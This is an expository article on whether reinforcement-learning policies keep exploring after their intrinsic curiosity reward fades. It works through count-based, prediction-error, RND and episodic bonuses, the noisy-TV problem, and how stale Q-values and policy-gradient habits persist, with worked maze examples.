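# Whether reinforcement-learning policies keep exploring after their intrinsic reward saturates

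## What it means for an exploration reward to run out

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward for the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. In many tasks the reward is so rare that the program never happens upon it. Researchers therefore often add a second reward, computed by the learning system itself, which is high wherever the program meets something new or hard to predict. This intrinsic reward, also called an exploration bonus or curiosity reward, shrinks during training as places become familiar. Once nothing within reach is new, the intrinsic reward is zero or close to it, and researchers can call it saturated. By then it has shaped the program's behaviour for much of the training run, and that behaviour may or may not persist without it.

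### An agent in a maze

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first chapter of its online introduction to reinforcement learning, defines the standard terms. The program is the agent, and the world it acts on is the environment. At each step the agent receives a description of the environment's current state and takes an action, then the environment changes and the agent receives a reward. If the description is incomplete, it is usually called an observation. This matters for exploration because an agent that receives only its present position cannot tell whether it has been there before.

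The running example is a small T-shaped maze with corridors one square wide. The agent starts at the foot of the stem, three moves below the junction. Each arm extends four moves from the junction, the left to a dead end and the right to the exit. The state is the square the agent occupies. The actions are up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. Entering the exit gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. An episode begins at the start square and ends when the agent reaches the exit or has made 20 moves.

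A policy is the rule that picks the agent's action in each state. It may select a single action or give each action a probability. In modern systems, a neural network computes the policy, and training changes the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the policy does.

An agent is trained to increase its return, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Most algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Let γ be 0.9. An agent that walks straight to the exit gets there on its seventh move, so its return from the start is 0.9^6, or about 0.53. An agent that first inspects the dead end reaches the exit on its fifteenth move, for a return of about 0.23. Discounting therefore penalizes the detour, even though the task reward contains no explicit penalty for looking around.

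The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward under a given policy. For the direct policy, the square next to the exit has a value of 1 and the junction has a value of 0.9^3, about 0.73. Algorithms also estimate the value of single actions, written Q(s, a), which is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. At the junction, going right has a value of 0.73. Going left has a value of 0.59, since the agent uses two extra moves to step into the left arm and come back. Under the Bellman equation, the value of a state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The estimates therefore improve backwards from the exit, square by square, as each square's estimate is updated from the estimate for the next.

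Q-learning stores estimated action values and picks the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly and often use a value estimate only to judge whether an action turned out better than expected.

### Paying for novelty

None of this helps an agent that has never reached the exit, because every reward it has received is zero and every action looks as good as any other. The simplest remedy is randomness. Under the ε-greedy rule, for example, the agent usually takes the best action it knows and occasionally takes a random one. But the direct route is only one of the 16,384 possible sequences of seven moves in four directions. An agent allowed 20 moves has better odds than 1 in 16,384, but the odds worsen with each square added to the corridor. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*,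 cite the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* as the notorious case of a task whose rewards are too sparse for random sampling to find.

The intrinsic reward gives the agent something to learn from in the meantime. The learning system adds it to the task reward (papers usually say extrinsic reward) and trains on the sum:

r = r_task + λ·r_int

The designer chooses λ to set how much novelty counts. The intrinsic term might come from a count of visits to each state, or from the error of a model that predicts what the agent will see. In the maze, every unvisited square now carries some reward, so moving into an unfamiliar corridor raises the return long before the agent reaches the exit.

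The drawback of a bonus that runs out is that the reward function changes during training. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) writes the bonus as a function of the state, the action and a set of parameters that determine how the system estimates novelty. When those parameters change, the same action in the same state earns a different reward, which makes the reward non-stationary.

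Chen and colleagues also point out that the policy that maximises the combined reward may not maximise the task reward. In their example, novelty lies everywhere on a map at the start of training, while the task rewards lie along the top, so the agent can raise its combined reward by wandering down the bottom corridor. In their Atari experiments, adding a novelty bonus to a standard policy-gradient algorithm helped greatly in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but the same algorithm did much better without the bonus in *James Bond*. They write that in games where exploration is easy, the agent explores unnecessarily even though the task reward is enough to guide it.

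### The expectation that curiosity fades

A bonus that runs out seems like the natural way to end this distraction. *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2022) states the usual view in passing, that over time the agent should become less "curious" and gradually shift to exploitation, meaning the use of what has already worked. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) explains the reasoning for a single policy that trains on the weighted sum. As exploration reduces the uncertainty in most states, the intrinsic reward tends to zero, and at convergence the policy is approximately a purely exploiting one. The paper adds that, in general, the designer may have to anneal the intrinsic term (shrink it on a schedule).

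In that statement, "at convergence" means the point where further training would no longer change the policy, without specifying when a real training run would reach it. Annealing λ to zero guarantees that the bonus is gone, even if the novelty estimate never settled, but the designer still has to find out what the policy does.

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) argue in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a good bonus should drive exploration early and then "naturally fade to zero", since a persistent one may bias the trained policy away from the best solution of the task. They study bonuses based on information gain, the amount by which a new observation reduces uncertainty about how the environment works. They prove that, under stated conditions, this bonus converges to zero as data accumulate, so the value function computed with the bonus converges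 to the value function of the task alone.

That corollary only compares a given policy's score with the bonus to its score without it. In the maze, it shows that the detour through the dead end will eventually score no more than its task return, while the direct route's score will stay the same. Whether the agent has switched to the direct route by then depends on the learning algorithm and on how much training remains. If the maze's exit gives no reward, the result is weaker still, because both routes end up with a score of zero and the objective no longer ranks one above the other.

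In practice, researchers do not simply wait for the bonus to fade. Schäfer and colleagues found that a bonus that fell slowly disrupted learning, while one that vanished quickly had too little effect on exploration. They built a test environment, Hallway, in which exploring and doing the task require different behavior. The agent starts at the left end of a corridor and earns 1 on first reaching a goal cell, then 1 more for every 10 steps it stays there. In some versions, the corridor continues past the goal with empty cells that offer only novelty. With 10 cells before the goal and 10 beyond it, they tried values of λ from 0.01 to 100 and saw no significant learning at the large or small values. They propose training two policies side by side, one on the combined reward to gather experience and one on the task reward alone to perform the task, so that the bonus never enters the second policy's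 training objective.

Restless behaviour in Hallway could also be mistaken for leftover exploration. Most of the conventionally trained agents learned to reach the goal and then stepped back and forth between it and the cell on its left. Schäfer and colleagues suggest this happened because standing still incurs a penalty of 0.01 per step, so the agents rarely discovered that staying put is eventually rewarded.

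Designers sometimes assume, without checking, that an agent will stop exploring once its curiosity reward shrinks to zero. If that assumption is wrong, the agent may keep seeking out new places and objects that its task doesn't require, even when the training dashboard shows a bonus of zero.

### Why an agent might still explore

Suppose training has run for a long time, the bonus in the maze has dwindled, and the agent still visits the dead end before going to the exit. This could mean three different things.

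The agent may still receive a small bonus at the dead end, and how much that matters depends on the other rewards available. Let b be the weighted bonus, λ·r_int, that the dead end gives on the agent's first arrival in an episode, and suppose every other square's bonus is gone. From the junction, the direct route has a return of 0.73. The detour collects b on the fourth move and the exit's reward on the twelfth, for a return of 0.73b + 0.31. The detour is therefore better when b is above roughly 0.57. Below that, an optimal policy ignores the dead end, even though the bonus can be well above zero. If the exit gives no reward, any positive b makes the dead end the best destination in the maze. A nearly zero bonus therefore explains little about the behavior of an agent with a large task reward, but it may fully explain the behavior of an agent with no task reward.

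Alternatively, the policy may lag behind its reward. Suppose b has reached exactly zero. The agent's estimate of the value of going left still rests on earlier episodes in which the dead end was worth visiting, and it takes further unrewarded visits to bring the estimate down. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) describes this problem for methods that learn action values, in which the bonus for reaching a new area persists in the estimate of Q, so agents tend to explore too much and may get stuck oscillating between neighbouring states. More training should remove this lag, at a speed that depends on the size of the updates and on whether the agent keeps returning to the states where its estimates are out of date.

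Alternatively, exploration may have become part of the policy, meaning that further training under the saturated reward would not remove it. In the simplest case, the policy keeps a fixed preference for turning left at the junction because nothing in training has removed it. A policy with some memory of where it has been could learn a general rule of heading for whichever corridor it has not yet entered. It would then search a maze it had never seen, whereas an agent with the fixed preference would just turn left there too. Only the general rule counts as a learned drive, which is a disposition to seek novelty that shows in the policy's behavior whatever reward it receives.

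A policy can explore without being rewarded for it because, in most designs, reward affects behaviour only by changing the policy's weights. During training the agent acts, and the algorithm records the rewards, works out which actions did better or worse than expected, and updates the weights accordingly. The policy network itself takes in an observation and outputs an action, usually without receiving the reward as an input. *Reward is not the optimization target* builds on this fact to argue more broadly that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and that a trained agent will not, as a rule, come to value the reward signal itself. The mechanical point follows from how the algorithms work and does not depend on that broader argument.

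The point does not apply to agents that receive their latest reward as part of the observation, or to planning systems that compute a bonus afresh each time they choose an action, because a change in the bonus alters their behaviour at once. In an ordinary policy network, though, the reward stops affecting behaviour once the weight updates stop. If the maze agent's weights are frozen early in training, when the dead end still carries a large bonus, the policy will keep visiting the dead end at the same rate whether the bonus there is 1, 0 or no longer computed. Freezing therefore removes any influence of the current reward, but it also preserves whatever the weights held at that moment, including a lag that another day of training would have erased.

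## Which intrinsic rewards fall to zero and which do not

Whether an intrinsic reward falls to zero depends on its formula. Caron and colleagues want a bonus to fade by itself once the agent's model has learned the local dynamics well, meaning how the environment responds to actions in that region. Some popular bonuses don't meet this standard because they stay high in noisy places however long the agent has been there. Others return to full strength at the start of every episode.

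### Counting visits

The simplest bonus uses the number of times the agent has been in a state:

b(s) = β/√N(s)

In the bonus β/√N(s), N(s) is the number of visits to state s over the whole of training, and β is a scale that the designer picks. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. Each tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many visits, so the bonus falls quickly at first, then slowly, and never reaches zero. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) mentions 1/N(s) as an alternative that other researchers have used. It falls faster, to 0.0001 after 10,000 visits. Over those 10,000 visits to one state, the square-root bonus adds up to almost 200 and the 1/N(s) bonus to just under 10, though both totals would keep growing without limit with further visits.

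A first-visit bonus gives 1 the first time the agent enters a state and 0 on every later visit. If the memory of visited states covers all of training, the total bonus cannot exceed the number of states, and the reward is exactly zero once the agent has visited them all. In practice, designers usually clear the memory between episodes, so the agent can earn the bonus for the same states again in each episode, and the reward does not permanently fall to zero.

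Counting states requires a rule for when two states are the same. In a large environment the agent meets most exact states at most once, so a reward based on exact counts would never fall, and designers count some feature of the state instead. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) shows how much the choice of feature matters. In one task from MiniHack, a suite of small dungeon games, the agent must cross a series of rooms with lava walls to reach a goal. The reward was based on counts of the agent's map position over all of training. When every episode used the same map, the trained agent's average reward on the task was 0.99. With three maps in rotation it was 0.59, with five 0.23, with ten 0.02, and with a new map every episode it was zero.

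Their explanation is that the position count does not distinguish between maps. Once the agent has used up the bonus in the top-left corner of one map, it gets no bonus there in any other map, even if the goal is in that corner. Counting the game's text messages instead, such as the one that appears when a door opens, brought the reward back to 0.99 even with unlimited maps. A saturated count bonus therefore means only that the counted feature has become familiar, and the agent may still be in a map it has never seen.

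### Prediction error and the noisy television

A second family uses a neural network that predicts what the agent will observe next. The bonus is the size of its mistake:

b(s, a) = ‖f(s, a) − s'‖²

where f(s, a) is the prediction and s' is what actually came. The intrinsic curiosity module, or ICM, belongs to this family. It measures the mistake in a learned summary of the observation, which it gets by training an encoder to work out which action connects one observation to the next. In a deterministic world, with a network large enough to represent the dynamics and enough data, the error goes to zero and so does the bonus.

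A prediction-error bonus does not fall to zero when the agent is predicting random noise. Suppose the dead end of the maze has a screen that shows black (0) or white (1) at random on every step. The best prediction under squared error is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the bonus at the screen is 0.25 on every step and further training cannot lower it. An agent that walks to the screen and bumps against the wall beside it until its 20 moves are up collects a discounted bonus of about 1.02λ, compared with 0.53 for the exit. If λ is above roughly 0.52, watching the screen earns more than leaving the maze.

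Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues separate four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the thing predicted, a model that lacks the information or capacity to predict it, and an optimiser that fails to find the best fit. Only the first indicates novelty. Uncertainty that more data can reduce is usually called epistemic, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness and remains however much data the model has.

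Burda and colleagues also saw the noisy-TV problem in a game with no television added. One of their comparison agents used the same method, except that its bonus came from errors in predicting features of the next observation. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game was set to repeat the agent's previous action at random, so near a doorway no model could predict whether one more step would carry the agent through. Its mean score was 400, against 8,152 for the agent with the bonus the paper proposes. They saw similar behaviour in *Private Eye* and *Pitfall!*, though in *Venture* the two agents scored about the same.

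The proposed bonus, random network distillation or RND, keeps the prediction error and changes the question. One network, the target, has random weights that never change. A second network learns to reproduce the target's output for the observations that the agent meets:

b(s) = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The target f always gives the same output for the same observation, and the predictor f̂ can have an architecture capable of representing f. The remaining sources of error are a lack of data and imperfect optimisation. The bonus should therefore fall towards zero, though the optimiser may never remove a small residue. To check that the error tracks novelty, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on handwritten zeros mixed with a varying number of images of another digit. The error on unseen images of that digit fell as its share of the training data grew. The bonus can therefore fade for a whole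 class of similar observations, including ones the agent has not yet seen.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" says that the intrinsic reward "disappears over time". How fast it disappears depends partly on how training is set up. When the experiments ran more copies of the game in parallel, the predictor's batch size was held fixed, because otherwise the predictor would have learned faster relative to the policy and the intrinsic reward would have disappeared sooner.

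### Rewards for learning

Learning progress is an older answer to noise. It rewards the improvement in the model instead of its mistakes:

b = (error before the update) − (error after the update)

with both errors measured on the same data. Burda and colleagues trace the approach to Schmidhuber (1991) and Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), among others. At the random screen the error is 0.25 before the update and 0.25 after it, so the bonus is zero. In a corridor that the model has mastered both errors are zero, and so is the bonus. If the designer measures the error on one fixed set of observations, the successive improvements add up to the starting error minus the final error, which caps the lifetime total.

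Burda and colleagues report that methods that reward a model's improvement require a lot of computation and are hard to scale. The bonus can also vanish while the dynamics are still unknown, because a model that is stuck on a learnable but difficult part of the environment makes no progress there.

Information gain puts the same idea in probabilistic terms. The system keeps a probability distribution over the unknown parameters θ of the environment, and the bonus is the drop in uncertainty after a new observation:

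b = H[p(θ | data)] − H[p(θ | data, s')]

where H is entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. Take the screen again, and suppose the agent starts out not knowing how often it turns white. After n observations, the next one is expected to yield about 1/(2n) units of information (in natural-log units). By the thousandth step that is 0.0005, while the prediction error is still 0.25.

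The convergence proof by Caron and colleagues covers dynamics in which the next state is an unknown function of state and action plus random noise. It requires a prior that does not rule out the true dynamics. Under further assumptions about smoothness, they show that the bonus shrinks like n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the number of samples, d is the combined dimension of the state and action, and α measures how smooth the dynamics are. With d = 2 and α = 2, the exponent is −1/3, so a tenfold reduction takes a thousand times as much data. With d = 10 and the same α, it takes ten million times as much. The rate assumes passive sampling, and they note that an agent choosing its own data may do better. Still, a bonus that converges to zero can stay far from zero throughout any practical training run.

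Exact calculations of this kind are infeasible for large networks, so practical systems approximate them. A common method trains several models on the same data and rewards the agent where their predictions disagree. If all the models assign equal probability to the screen's two outcomes, the disagreement is zero. In a small regression problem with extra noise in the middle of the range, Caron and colleagues found that total predictive uncertainty peaked in the noisy region, but the information-based measure stayed low there because the models already had plenty of data. In such systems, the reward approaches zero only to the extent that the models come to agree.

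### Bonuses that return with every episode

An episodic bonus resets at the start of each episode. The first-visit version is 1 if N_e(s) = 1 and 0 otherwise, where N_e(s) counts visits to state s within the current episode. Once the agent has visited every state it can reach, it earns no more bonus until the next episode.

In the maze, the direct route earns seven first-visit payments, one for each square after the start, including the exit. The detour through the dead end earns eleven. With γ = 0.9, the extra payments add about 1.08λ to the return, and the delay in reaching the exit takes away 0.30. The detour is better whenever λ is above about 0.28. That comparison is the same in the first episode and the millionth, so training never brings a point at which the optimal agent gives up the detour. (The agent does need some record of where it has been in the episode, or it cannot turn left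 at the junction once and right the next time.)

E3B, short for exploration via elliptical episodic bonuses, extends this to environments where exact states rarely repeat. It describes each state by a vector of learned features φ(s) and computes

b(s_t) = φ(s_t)ᵀ [ Σ φ(s_i)φ(s_i)ᵀ + ρI ]⁻¹ φ(s_t)

where the sum covers the earlier steps of the current episode, I is the identity matrix and ρ is a small constant. The bonus is large when the features point in a direction that the episode has not yet covered. If every state had its own separate feature, the formula would reduce to 1/(n + ρ) for a state that the agent had already visited n times in the episode. Henaff and colleagues used ρ = 0.1 in their MiniHack runs. On that setting the simplified version gives 10 on the first visit, 0.91 on the second and 0.11 on the tenth, then 10 again when the next episode begins.

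Many published methods combine a lifetime term with an episodic one, and how they combine them determines whether the reward falls to zero. NovelD multiplies an RND-based term by an episodic first-visit indicator, so the reward falls to zero when the RND term does. AGAC adds an episodic count term, β/√N_e(s), to a reward for differing from a network that imitates the policy, so the sum can never fall below the episodic term. RIDE multiplies 1/√N_e(s) by how much the agent's action changed the learned features of the state. It has no lifetime novelty term, so it persists as long as actions change those features. A designer can also restore a lifetime bonus by resetting its counts, as C-BET does.

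A bonus that refills every episode can fail to steer the agent toward places it has not tried in earlier episodes. Henaff and colleagues describe an environment with several equally long corridors, only one of which holds a reward, and episodes just long enough to walk down one. Every corridor yields the same episodic bonus, so the agent has no incentive to try a different one next time. A lifetime bonus shrinks in the corridors already visited, which makes the others more attractive. In a MiniHack task with a similar structure, the agent earned an average reward of 0.96 with the lifetime count bonus and 0.10 with the episodic bonus, whose results varied widely between runs.

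### Decay curves from training runs

Few papers plot the bonus itself, but Henaff and colleagues plotted the two factors of the E3B × NovelD bonus separately on four MiniHack tasks. The lifetime factor started high, dropped quickly and then fell more slowly. The episodic factor had a narrower range and was larger for most of training. It first dipped, probably because the learned features were still changing, then rose as the policy got better at collecting it. It fell again once the agent began to earn the task reward.

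That last fall could not have come from a lifetime of accumulated visits, because the episodic bonus resets at the start of every episode. Henaff and colleagues take it as a sign that the agent had found the goal and was switching from exploring to exploiting. If so, the bonus fell because the behaviour changed. Any plotted bonus has this ambiguity, because it depends on both the formula and where the agent chose to go.

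The different rates of decay may also explain why multiplying bonuses worked better than adding them. Across 16 tasks, adding a lifetime bonus to E3B gave no meaningful improvement, with weights on the lifetime term from 1 to 100,000, while multiplying E3B by RND or NovelD helped a great deal. The researchers suggest that the shrinking lifetime term becomes negligible beside the episodic term in a sum but keeps its influence at any scale in a product, because a state with twice the lifetime novelty still earns twice the bonus.

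A faster decline appears in work by Song and Sun (2021), in *PC-MLP*. Their algorithm plans inside a learned model of the environment and keeps every earlier policy, so that the bonus can reflect what all of them have covered:

b(s, a) = min{ 2c·√(φ(s, a)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(s, a)), H }

Here Σ accumulates the features visited by all the policies so far, c sets the scale of the bonus, and the episode length H caps it. The bonus behaves like a count bonus for continuous states. Song and Sun tested it on Mountain Car, where a car must get to the top of a hill. Each action carries a small penalty, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 100 and ends the episode. The average bonus per step fell to nearly zero within the first few rounds of training, and they conclude that the algorithm had finished exploring.

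That is plausible for Mountain Car, whose state consists of just two numbers, position and speed. But the curve averages over the states the current policy visited during evaluation. A policy that drove straight to the goal through familiar states would produce the same curve even if other regions were unexplored, so in a larger environment a flat line near zero would be much weaker evidence of full exploration.

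An average can also hide spikes in the bonus within an episode. Burda and colleagues plotted the RND bonus over the episode of *Montezuma's Revenge* in which their agent first picked up a torch. The torch produced the largest spike, but there were smaller ones at relatively rare events that the agent had already experienced several times, such as losing a life or narrowly escaping an enemy.

### What a hundredth of a point is worth

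"Nearly zero" on such a plot needs some arithmetic before it means anything. Take the count bonus with β = 1, a weight of λ = 1, and a region in which the agent has visited every state 10,000 times. The bonus is 0.01 a step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a steady 0.01 is worth

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.99² × 0.01 + … = 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1

which is as much as a task reward of 1 received now. The stream really is almost steady: a hundred further steps in one state would only lower its bonus from 0.01 to 0.00995. The same 0.01 is worth 0.1 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 10 at 0.999.

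Suppose the agent can either collect a task reward of 1, which ends the episode, or keep wandering among these frequently visited states. If the episode has no time limit, the two choices are worth the same. After 40,000 visits to each state, the bonus is 0.005 and the stream of future bonuses is worth 0.5, so the task reward is clearly better. The bonuses in these two situations would look the same on a graph whose vertical axis runs from 0 to 1, so a bonus that looks saturated can still be large enough to affect what the agent does.

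A leftover intrinsic reward affects the agent's choices only when some options yield more of it than others. If the agent collects 0.01 a step whatever it does, the bonus doesn't change which option is best. But if collecting the task reward ends the episode, the agent loses the bonuses it would have collected by continuing, so the two rewards conflict. Burda and colleagues avoid that particular conflict in their main RND runs. They discount the intrinsic reward at 0.99 but let its return continue past "game over", so ending an episode does not in itself lose the agent its future bonuses.

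Rescaling can also keep the reward used in training from shrinking as much as the raw bonus. The scale of prediction errors varies between games and over training, so Burda and colleagues divide the intrinsic reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of intrinsic returns, and Henaff and colleagues use a similar correction. If the estimate gives most weight to recent values, it shrinks along with the bonus, and the division partly restores the bonus's original size. If the estimate averages over all of training, it shrinks much more slowly, and most of the decline remains. A plot of the raw prediction error may therefore show almost no bonus while the policy is still training on a sizable reward.

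### An infinite total and a zero average

The count bonus tends to zero, but its sum over time grows without limit. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) analyses how this affects an agent's objective. Its example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent's first action permanently sets the machine to one of two modes. In inspection mode, the machine immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and its display then stays off. In play mode, the display shows random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows, and the machine does not reveal whether the alarm will ring. The agent can observe the alarm itself in both modes.

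Some rewards never fade here. If the agent earns more for observations it predicted were less likely, the optimal policies at every discount factor below 1 are exactly those that skip the inspection and watch the display. This is a proven case of the noisy-television problem. Empowerment, which rewards the agent for its influence over what it will observe, has the same optimal policies. It stays at one bit on every second step for as long as the display is active.

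For the count bonus, Viteri and colleagues sort observations into four labels and give a bonus of 1/√(N + 1) for a label that has already come up N times. Whatever the agent does, its total bonus after H steps is between √H and 4√H. The total is at least √H because no label can come up more than H times, so each of the H bonuses is at least 1/√H. It is at most 4√H because the bonuses for n occurrences of one label add up to at most 2√n, and this bound, summed over the four labels, is largest when each label comes up H/4 times. After a million steps, every policy has a total bonus between 1,000 and 4,000, an average of 0.001 to 0.004 per step.

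As H goes to infinity, every policy's total reward becomes infinite and its long-run average falls to zero. A policy that inspects, one that plays forever and one that presses the same button forever therefore tie on both measures, as all policies do in the maze once the bonus is gone and the exit gives no reward. The objective gives the agent no reason either to stop exploring or to continue. Viteri and colleagues study exact optima rather than what a learning algorithm would find, so their result leaves open which of the tied policies a trained agent would end up with.

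Over a finite horizon, the policies can be ranked again. For any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the count bonus skips the inspection. After 10,000 steps, the bounds give the inspecting agent a total of at most 202 and the playing agent at least 278. By then the playing agent has averaged only about 0.03 a step, but its lead keeps growing with the horizon.

Information gain can also produce a tie, but with a finite total. With the alarm probabilities that Viteri and colleagues use, the agent starts with two bits of uncertainty, and every policy yields exactly two bits in expectation if it runs forever, because watching the alarm for long enough removes almost all doubt. Information gain favours inspection when the horizon is finite or the discount factor is below 1. In the undiscounted infinite total, an agent that inspects ties with one that never does, even though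 inspection reveals after one step whether the alarm will ring, while an agent that never inspects can never be certain if the alarm stays silent.

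## How a vanishing reward changes a policy, and how slowly

After a bonus falls to zero, traces of it remain in the agent's action values or policy weights, and often in a buffer of old experience. How long the agent keeps exploring depends on how the algorithm overwrites those traces, which can take anywhere from a few dozen updates to thousands. A policy-gradient learner that receives no reward at all may never overwrite them.

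### Values that outlive the bonus

Q-learning moves an action value a fraction α, the learning rate, towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s', ·) − Q(s, a) ]

The target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Take an action that returns the agent to the same state, such as bumping against a wall beside an interesting screen, and suppose each bump used to earn a bonus of 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the value of bumping settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. Then the bonus drops to zero. As long as bumping still has the highest value in that state, the target is 0.99 times the action's own old value, and the update reduces to

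Q ← [1 − α(1 − γ)] Q

With α = 0.1, each update multiplies the value by 0.999. The value halves in about 693 updates and takes about 2,300 to fall below 1, the value of a competing action. Until then, a greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest value, keeps bumping into the wall and receives no reward.

The decay is slow because the stale value appears in its own target. An action that ends the episode has no future value in its target, so each update multiplies its value by 1 − α, or 0.9, and the same fall from 10 to 1 takes 22 updates. Values in a corridor decay at speeds between these two. If a bonus of 1 disappears from the end of a four-move corridor where the episode ends, the value of the last move halves in about seven trips. The value of the first move takes about 37 trips to halve, because each square's estimate starts to fall only after the next square's has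 started to fall.

These figures count updates to a single action value, not training steps. If the agent stops visiting a region, that region's values in a table stay as they were at the last visit. A corridor that looked promising early on can therefore keep its inflated value indefinitely after the agent leaves it for something better, and can attract the agent again once the values of the alternatives have fallen.

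The effect of falling values on behaviour also depends on how the agent turns values into actions. If the values of two actions shrink tenfold, from 10 and 8 to 1 and 0.8, a greedy agent still chooses the first. It can keep its old route however small the values become, as long as they shrink in proportion. A softmax policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's value and the temperature τ sets how much differences in value matter. At τ = 1, its probability of choosing the first action falls from 88% to 55% when the values shrink tenfold. That probability approaches 50% as they shrink further, so the agent's movement becomes increasingly random.

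This drift can begin while the values are still large. If both actions lead back to the same state, they have identical targets once the bonus is gone. If the algorithm also updates them equally often, the difference between their values shrinks by 10% per update. After 22 updates, a gap of 2 has shrunk to 0.2 and the softmax policy chooses the two actions almost equally often, though the higher value is still about 9.8.

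In *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, Morere and Ramos described how old bonuses persist in Q and also tested what happens when a designer switches the bonus off. They used tabular Q-learning with α = 0.1 and a bonus of 0 the first time the agent tries an action in a state and −1 every time it repeats one. The task was Cliff Walking, in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. A fall brings a penalty of 1 and returns the agent to the start. After 30 episodes they set the weight of the bonus to zero and stopped all learning. The conventional agent, trained on the sum of the two rewards, then did much worse. The comparison agent kept two tables, Q for the task and U for exploration, and acted on Q + κU. With κ set to zero, it acted on Q alone and its returns stayed high.

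The test was repeated in Taxi, a small grid in which the agent collects a passenger and earns 1 for delivering them to the right place. It loses 0.1 for each pick-up or drop-off in the wrong place. This time, exploration stopped once five test episodes in a row had scored above 0.1. Each agent reached this threshold in nine of ten runs, after an average of 111 episodes for the two-table agent and 242 for the conventional agent. Afterwards, the two-table agent averaged 0.08 and the conventional agent −33.26, with a very wide spread. The conventional agent's average is equivalent to more than 330 wrong pick-ups and drop-offs.

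A score that bad suggests the agent was stuck in a loop. During learning, the penalty for repetition would have pushed it out of any loop, but a frozen table has no such correction, which is probably why performance fell so far. The Cliff Walking test therefore shows how much exploration reward was mixed into Q at the moment of the switch, but not how quickly further training would have removed it. In another run, Morere and Ramos stopped exploration after 20 episodes and restarted it 10 episodes later, and both agents resumed improving at a similar rate.

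### When the policy gradient is zero

Action values decay without any reward because discounting pulls them down. Policy-gradient methods have no such pull. The network outputs a number for each action, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For a single decision, the expected update to the logit of action a is

Δθ(a) = η π(a) [ r(a) − r̄ ]

where η is the step size, π(a) is the action's current probability and r̄ is the average reward under the current policy. The bracket is the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the version for many states, which also multiplies by how often the agent visits each state. If every reward is zero, every advantage is zero and so is the expected update. An agent that turned left 95% of the time for the sake of the bonus will, on this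 arithmetic, turn left 95% of the time however long training continues.

In practice, the old bonus may keep strengthening the habit for a while after the bonus has gone. Many policy-gradient systems train a second network, the critic, to estimate the value V of each state, and calculate the advantage of a move as r + γV(s') − V(s). If the critic still assigns a high value to the dead end, a step towards it gets a positive advantage, and the update makes that step more likely. This stops once the critic has lowered its estimate, which can be as slow as the change in the Q-values above if the critic learns from its own predictions.

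A task reward can still change the policy after the intrinsic reward vanishes, but it does so slowly if the agent rarely takes the rewarded action. Suppose the agent has two actions, left and right, with a gap of 3 between their logits, so that it goes left with probability 0.953. Left now earns nothing and right earns a task reward of 0.1. The average reward is only 0.0047 because the agent so rarely goes right. With learning rate η, the left logit falls by 0.953 × 0.0047η and the right logit rises by 0.047 × 0.0953η, both about 0.0045η. The gap therefore shrinks by about 0.009η per expected update. If the agent chose each action half the time, the same reward would shrink the gap by 0.05η, more than five times as fast.

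A strong habit fades most slowly, for two reasons visible in those numbers. The agent seldom tries the better action, and the habitual action never looks much worse than average because it makes up nearly all of the average. The table shows how many expected updates make the two actions equally likely when η is 0.1. The last column is for an update without the factor π(a).

| Starting gap in logits | Probability of the habit | Updates with the softmax gradient | Updates without the factor π(a) |
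|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 220 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 1,300 | 300 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 20,800 | 600 |

How fast the agent unlearns the habit also depends on the size of the task reward. In the maze, with an exit reward of 1, the direct route and the detour differ by about 0.42 at the junction, so the agent would unlearn the same habit roughly four times as fast as in this example. If the exit gave no reward, the agent would not unlearn the habit at all.

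With three or more actions, the habit can grow even though a better action exists. Suppose the agent takes the habitual action (reward 0) with probability 0.94, a better one (reward 0.1) with probability 0.01, and a harmful one (reward −1) with probability 0.05. The harmful action lowers the average reward to −0.049, so the habitual action is better than average. Its logit rises at 0.046η while the better action's rises at only 0.0015η, so the better action becomes less likely at first.

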